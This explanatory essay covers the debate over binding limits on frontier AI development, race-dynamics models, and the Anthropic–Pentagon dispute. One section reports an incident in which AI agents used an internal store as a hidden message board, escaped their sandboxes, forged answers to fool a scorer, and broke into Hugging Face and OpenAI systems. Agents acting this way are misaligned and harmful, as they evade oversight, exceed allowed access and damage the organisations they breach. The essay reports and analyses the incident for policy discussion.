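# Should AI safety advocates keep pressing for binding limits on AI development?

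## What is a binding limit on AI, and who wants one?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. People who work on AI policy call these companies frontier developers. Several of their leaders have warned that AI could lead to catastrophe. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some of the companies' own staff have argued about whether to slow AI development and who should have the power to do so. By early December 2026, the US Congress had passed none of the bills that would let officials halt dangerous training.

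A binding limit is a rule on building or using AI that someone other than the developer can enforce, with a penalty or by stopping the work. Much of the argument concerns how binding limits differ from voluntary commitments, which are promises a company makes about its own conduct. The company can change these promises, and no outsider can enforce them.

### Three tests

To tell whether a rule binds, it helps to ask who sets it, who can check compliance, and what happens on a breach.

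On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of company pledges. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into computer systems. They will work out the standards themselves at regular meetings. Auditors will check compliance, but the text doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what they measure. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it and a breach carries no penalty.

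Companies can withdraw pledges of this kind whenever they like. Google announced in 2018, after employees protested, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and it withdrew the promise in 2025. Peter Wildeford uses this example in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, but he still sees some value in pledges. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a promise that most of an industry keeps can acquire legal weight after an accident.

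A transparency law does better on all three tests. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek fines from those that do not. Such a law is a binding limit, but a narrow one, because a developer may fully comply by truthfully describing a dangerous model and the weak precautions around it.

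Under a licence, the developer must satisfy a regulator before it acts. Working without permission is itself an offence, and the regulator can stop the work by withdrawing permission. Aircraft and medicines already need this sort of approval, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same comparison in a proposal of 30 November 2026. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposal would have government agencies or licensed private testers examine frontier models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would license the assessors rather than the models, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

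### Limits on development and limits on use

A limit on development restricts what a company may train, while a limit on use restricts what a customer or an army may do with an existing model. Google's promise about weapons and surveillance was largely about use, and so is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A cap on how fast AI may improve its own successors is a limit on development.

Limits on training AI models are separate from limits on using them. A government could forbid the training of more powerful models and still put existing ones into weapons, or forbid such weapons and leave training alone. Between training and release, a company may also use a new model internally, sometimes without ever intending to sell it. Rules that take effect at public release don't cover this period. Amodei's proposal would therefore require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a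 frontier model or using one internally.

### What advocates ask for

The demands below run from the mildest to the most severe, judged by how much freedom each would take from a developer.

1. Disclosure. Developers must publish risk assessments and report accidents. Mandatory incident reporting is among the leading ideas in Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
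2. Outside audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a policy group, wants audits of every frontier developer. A more intrusive version is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's.
3. Power to block a model. A regulator can forbid a release or suspend work. Under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could do so in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".
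4. Speed limit. Amodei proposes that for 60 to 90 days after a much more capable model appears, its developer may not use it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. The target is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their more capable successors, which in its full form involves no humans.
5. Pause, a temporary halt to training or releasing more capable models. A campaign group called Irreplaceable wants one for all frontier development, so that Congress has time to write good law.
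6. Permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligence for good and pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist. Companies that broke the law could face break-up and their executives decades in prison, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports.

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold. In their summary, a system counts if it matches human cognitive performance or is capable enough to dominate humans.

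How much a demand would restrict a developer is separate from whether anyone can enforce it. Anthropic has delayed the first main stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, but it chose this small pause and can end it. An audit law would restrict the company far less, yet the company could be forced to comply with it.

The steps also overlap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asks for pacing, meaning that capability should grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he says plainly that this does not mean halting training. Yet his November proposal would let an agency block the training of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. For a company whose training is blocked, this is a conditional pause, which starts only when a stated danger sign appears. The proposal gives no figures for the thresholds, so nobody can yet say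 how often it would block training.

### Accommodation, pressing and the ground between

Advocates who agree about the danger still disagree about how to deal with the people in charge. Some favor accommodation, which means taking powerful actors' choices about AI as given and working to make those choices safer. Others favor pressing, which means continuing to demand binding limits even when those in power reject them. The disagreement is partly about tactics, so someone who wants only modest audits may still press hard for them.

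Sceptics of catastrophic risk take no side in this dispute because they doubt its premise. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

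Company leaders who take the risk seriously mostly accept that development will go on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He also relies on a race to the top, the theory that a careful, successful company leads its rivals to copy its safety practices. He therefore accepts that companies will keep competing to develop AI, but asks Congress to set binding rules for all of them.

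On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the first threshold depending on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Their proposal is hard to classify by the tests above. The Greek outlet InfoCom points out in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

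Groups that seek moderate laws lean toward pressing for binding limits. Wildeford applauds voluntary commitments as a first step but argues that competition will weaken them unless they become regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but said that Anthropic had lobbied in the opposite direction. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short to keep AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Bullock's and Yoon's replies appear in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

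Pause and ban campaigns want the strictest limits. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, have given them a useful argument, which Common Dreams also reports. They say regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, and companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". Much of the disagreement between moderates and abolitionists is about how well testing can identify dangerous models. If Westover and Sheffield are right, audits and powers to block models could do harm by reassuring people. If testing can catch the worst models, the case for going straight to a ban is much weaker.

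### From the pause letter to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. (Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because researchers could have learned little from such weak models about controlling stronger ones.) The laboratories instead made promises to the White House and then at international summits, and by the Paris summit of February 2025 most large developers had published a safety framework. Support for a slowdown grew in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* dates the change to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone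 unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated means of pausing, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international way to slow development. Amodei's first essay came on 12 September and the White House accord on 29 September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and that more than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Amodei, Altman and Brockman published their proposals on 30 November. In the first days of December Irreplaceable opened a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, and Sanders said he would bring back his bill in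 January.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July disclosure that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face did more than any other event to change the debate. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, attacked it without any human telling them to.

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, many of which have no internet access and no channel to other agents. But the agents could install software from an internal store. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent left a note in that store asking others for a missing file. Others began to use the store as a message board, and by the end of the month some had used it to reach the internet. One internal team noticed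 in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed.

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise started a new board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, later sent three investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July.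 Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the answers. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so hundreds of agents tried to fool it. Some looked for clues on Hugging Face, using login credentials they had found exposed on the internet. By 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, while a few refused.

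Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led staff to the cause, three days after Hugging Face announced a breach without knowing who was behind it. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded similar cheating, and that these tests had lacked the safeguards it uses for released products. Its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

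Both camps can cite this episode. OpenAI stopped valuable work at its own expense and gave outsiders more than a thousand complete transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues call an excellent precedent. But OpenAI had also written the rules that failed, and its staff had let the tests continue after two warnings. It asked for the outside review and confined it mainly to the week of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The investigators had six days on the premises and took no payment. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they flagged it. Outside authorities used compulsion only in late August,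 when Alabama's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena and other states told it to preserve its documents.

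## Why do developers and states keep racing if their leaders fear the risks?

Within months of the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's call for pacing, but none of their companies left the race. Employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition blamed competitive pressure, and Axios described the situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows alone expects to lose to its rivals.

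Both camps draw on this idea. People who favour accommodation infer that the race will continue whatever campaigners say, so advocates should help the racers to be careful. Those who favour pressing for binding limits argue that companies need an outside rule, because any company that stopped first would fall behind.

### How competition wears down safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the idea into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner then avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much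 the team minds losing.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team makes a small cut to its safety, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also increases the risk in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ / (e × n). Every team makes the same calculation, so they all cut safety and none gets ahead.

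With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so half of all races end in disaster. With five such teams, 80% do. If the two rivals are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the two bitter rivals' risk rises from 50% to 67%. This model doesn't capture how transparency could help teams catch a cheat, because, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, its teams choose once and never react to each other.

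### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that competition can wear down safety but argue that companies can sometimes escape it. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. In their account, a company weighs four outcomes: both companies take care (a), it takes care alone (b), it cuts corners alone (c), or both cut corners (d). If it thinks its rival will take care with probability p, it should do the same when

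p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Changing any of these five quantities in the right direction helps. Companies can build trust, which raises p, or share the gains from careful work. Someone can also protect the careful company from ruin, take away the profit from cheating, or make mutual carelessness worse for both companies.

Drug companies also profit from speed, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for their failures. They also compare two industry self-regulation schemes, and note that the one run by American nuclear operators has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. Their paper is about cooperation between companies, but its most encouraging cases involve industries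 that are also subject to legal enforcement.

### Two developers and a prize of 100

A hypothetical example shows how strongly the incentive to race depends on the size of the feared loss. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which they can collect only if no disaster occurs. If a disaster occurs, each developer loses L.

- If both go slowly, the risk of disaster is 5% and each has an equal chance of the prize.
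- If both race, the risk is 30% and the chances are still equal.
- If only one races, the risk is 20% and the racer takes the prize nine times out of ten.

If both go slowly, each can expect a payoff of 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × L, where L is the loss from a disaster. If L is 100, so that a disaster is as bad as the whole prize is good, the expected payoff is 42.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

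| Outcome for one developer | L = 100 | L = 200 | L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 42.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| It races, its rival slows | 52 | 32 | 12 |
| It slows, its rival races | −12 | −32 | −52 |
| Both race | 5 | −25 | −55 |

At L = 100, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 52 instead of 42.5 if the rival slows, and 5 instead of −12 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each gets 5, although each would have got 42.5 if both had slowed. Both developers already know the risks exactly and neither wants a disaster, so repeating the warnings would not change their choices.

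When L is between about 163 and 270, each developer does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is slowing or racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both developers slowing is a stable outcome even without punishment, but so is both racing. At L = 200, a developer should slow only if it is more than 56% sure that its rival will. Above 270, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

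With L at 100 again and a penalty above 9.5 for racing, a developer that races alone ends up with less than the 42.5 it would get from a joint slowdown, so neither developer gains by breaking one. But a developer that expects its rival to race would still race unless the penalty is above 17. Above 17, a developer does better by slowing whatever its rival does.

These figures assume that every racer gets caught. If an enforcer catches only half of them, the penalties must double, to above 19 and 34. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, a penalty of 9.5 would be $95 billion, and few legislatures would set a fine that high. That is one reason to give a regulator the power to stop the work. A voluntary commitment would hold a company back at L = 100 only if the damage to its reputation from breaking the commitment were worth at least 9.5.

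The example also suggests that advocates need enforcement if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but that inspection and credible promises may be enough in an assurance game. Evidence that the danger is greater than developers think can move them from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

### Which game are they playing?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Arriving first is worth A, arriving second is worth B, and a rushed system costs both countries c. A careful country beats a hurried one with probability x. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination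 game if it is smaller. For example, if a careful country would win only one time in ten, the dilemma holds when the difference in value between first and second place is more than 2.5 times the shared cost.

Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose each round whether to hold back, until AGI arrives. In this version, restraint lasts longer if careful development earns good returns in the meantime and AGI still looks distant. When the prize for reaching AGI outweighs the danger, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, which is a reason to agree on limits early.

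*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the probability of catastrophe to draw the line between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once that probability passes 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have given estimates of 10% or more, while Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the risk isn't zero. On these numbers, some leaders could already support a joint halt out of self-interest. A commenter objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may also see winning as a matter of life and death. If so, the ratio could be much lower than nine.

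The race may also not be a dilemma, because both sides may prefer it to mutual caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players would earn 68 each if nothing went wrong, while two careful players would earn 59 each. Both players prefer the reckless race unless the risk of ruin is above about 13%. Sceptics of catastrophic risk, such as Jensen Huang, would presumably see the real race this way.

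### When would a moratorium serve a state's own interest?

Critics of a ban on superintelligence often say that no state would keep to one, because each gains by cheating. In May 2026 Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replied that this depends on how costly a loss of control would be. In their model two states each choose to race or to pause, and four variables determine which choice is better:

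- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- the uncertainty, σ, about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which inflicts a loss of C on both states. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit, so C can be many times greater than the value of victory.

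When its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. Loss of control must therefore be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The threshold for pausing while the rival races is much higher, about 8.9. Between these values the states are in an assurance game, which the paper calls the world of "Trust". Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure of winning by a sprint has less reason to try one.

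A race between uneven rivals is harder to stop than one between equals. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states raced or both paused. The leader would then pause whatever the laggard did, but the laggard would race because that is its only real chance of winning. Two equal states could keep a mutual pause at the same C.

The argument depends on some generous assumptions. The model treats each state as a single rational actor that chooses once, and both states agree on C. In the model, pausing removes all danger, yet a state that pauses can still win the race, so a "moratorium" is more like perfectly safe development than a ban, which would deny both sides the prize. The model also leaves out verification between states, which a lasting agreement would probably need.

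Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe C is high. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024: open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and new government safety institutes. They concede that the room for a moratorium still looks small. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. More recent signs are mixed at best. Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter writer Alberto.

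### What the simple models leave out

Disagreement about L may matter most. Suppose that in the example above one developer puts L at 100 and the other at 300. The less worried developer will race and the more worried one will slow down, whatever the other does, so the less worried one wins the prize nine times out of ten. This kind of race tends to favor the least worried developer. Persuading the most careful developers to be more careful still, as some accommodationists hope to do, could make this worse unless their example changes what rivals do.

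Secrecy also makes racing harder to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If outrunning that research carries little danger, the firms always race. If the danger is high, a permanent race is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can stably either race or keep to the speed of safety research. They can sustain the slower speed because each knows that if it starts racing, its rival will too. But if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, its rival will respond too late for that threat to deter it. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and one firm races in secret for six months. By the time its rival finds out, it has a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators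 could help by revealing internal progress early. Such information did harm in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it helps here because the firms can respond to what they learn.

The number of companies is another reason they keep racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period in which AI takes over AI research. Each bears only part of the danger it creates but keeps all the benefit of arriving early. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. A common speed rule that best served their joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If one developer slowed to that pace alone, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would still be 57%. With four developers instead of three, each would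 race at the maximum speed the model allows.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and presents it as an illustration, not a forecast. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%. But the rule is close to a pause, because it cuts research to less than a thousandth of computing power. If the rule is allowed to add no more than a year, the risk falls only from 75% to 47%.

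The audits in the White House accord set no limit on speed. Gan finds that making each developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of a twentieth, would lower the racing risk from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger if developers didn't respond by racing faster. Audits may be worth having, but by Gan's account they don't remove the reason to race.

### Investors, shareholders and armies

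The money at stake makes it harder to slow down alone. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a record one-third of US wealth is in those shares. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year. They also report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

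In the models, investors encourage racing mainly by shortening companies' time horizons. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race more readily when they care less about the distant future, and Abraham and colleagues find the same when racing brings larger short-term gains. A company that has to raise money every year or report to shareholders every quarter faces both pressures. A stock listing adds to them because more people stand to lose if growth slows. It also makes the company's warnings harder to interpret. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's listing, though he thinks Amodei is mostly honest.

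Capital commitments also encourage racing, since a developer that has ordered chips and data centres must pay for them whether or not it trains a new model. Axios calls the construction boom the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this plan to argue against an American ban. But a limit on training need not leave the chips idle. In Gan's model, a developer that does less research has more computing power to sell to customers, so spending already committed is a weaker argument against slowing research than against restricting sales.

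Military demand gives governments their own reason to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that a rival state would then have strong reason to fear an American race, which would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. It therefore calls the situation a trust dilemma and favours cooperation. A government that decides to race instead will want the most capable models for its armed forces as soon as they exist. It is then a major customer of the companies it is supposed to restrain, and a developer that holds a model back risks losing the contract and the government's goodwill.

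## Must advocates accept that governments will use AI as they wish?

A government that buys frontier models may want to use them in ways their developer thinks dangerous. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for two purposes, and the Trump administration responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work. The dispute led the technology analyst Ben Thompson to argue that a private company cannot expect to keep powerful AI out of a government's control. If he is right, advocates may be wasting their effort asking for limits on how governments use AI.

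### The demand for "any lawful use"

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed both sides' emails and memos. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides to kill. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it could rely only on the contract. The Pentagon accepted these terms, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

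That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to all suppliers with an AI strategy that called for "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. According to Defense One (2026), AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that covers military force in general.

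Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from military procurement. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the demand a "simple, commonsense request".

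Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said its contracts had never included the two disputed uses. It also said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Late that night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it kept the same two red lines, but OpenAI let the Pentagon define "lawful", "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons", as jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* explains. Altman reasoned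 that an elected government should settle such questions. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater".

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei a new contract draft and told him "we are very close here". The talks failed, and on 9 March Anthropic sued, challenging the designation under one statute in California and under the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

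Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* describes them as "far more sympathetic to the government". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

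On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The Pentagon had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The government's remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair procedure. She added that the Pentagon remained free to buy AI elsewhere.

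On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute before the appeals court covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the one in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his reasoning that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

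The different wording of the two statutes explains part of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin saw its actions as retaliation for criticism, while Katsas saw them as a buyer rejecting a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling set aside the much wider ban that Trump and Hegseth had announced.

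Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that under the ruling, a law aimed at hostile foreign actors could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader list than the two uses at issue in court (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

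### Thompson's argument

Thompson writes the newsletter Stratechery, where he published "Anthropic and Alignment" on 2 March. Gruber (2026), another technology writer, quotes its central passage. The reasoning, with one step filled in from a later interview, runs as follows:

1. Laws and rights depend in the end on power, between states and within them.
2. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are strong enough to change what the United States is free to do. It can bomb Iran, but not North Korea.
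3. AI may become such a capability, as Amodei himself has often said.
4. A company that decides how such AI may be used is building a power base that could rival the military.
5. No government will tolerate a private rival of that kind.

Thompson concluded that the government would destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepted a subservient position and left decisions about how its AI is used to Congress and the president.

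Stratechery's own summary, by Sharp and Thompson, called Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable". Thompson soon told the talk show TBPN that the essay was "not a normative article" and that he regretted not saying so in it. By "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to those with power, not to him. He thought the supply-chain designation was probably too broad, and he shared Anthropic's worry about surveillance. He said he aimed to predict how states would behave, and he thought Anthropic had failed to plan for that behavior.

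Some readers disputed that the essay only made a prediction. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* points out that the essay ends by advising Anthropic to align itself with reality.

### Does the prediction tell anyone what to advocate?

The podcaster Rob Wiblin accepts that Thompson may be broadly right about how powerful actors behave. But he objects that the essay moves from what governments will do to what people should accept, because a harmful act can be predictable and still deserve opposition.

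Predictions do matter to advice, because they affect how we judge an action's chance of success and the harm it could do. If refusing will certainly ruin a company and achieve nothing, the company has good reason to give way. An advocate who wants Congress to restrict military AI has a different chance of success, and Thompson says little about it in his essay. His prediction is about a company that sets its own conditions, so a campaign for legislation could still succeed even if he is right.

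Thompson's prediction has also been only partly right so far. By late November 2026, neither of his options had come about. Anthropic still refused both uses, and Amodei still ran the company. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, the largest sum any company had raised in a stock listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government did try to hurt Anthropic, as Thompson expected, and Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars.

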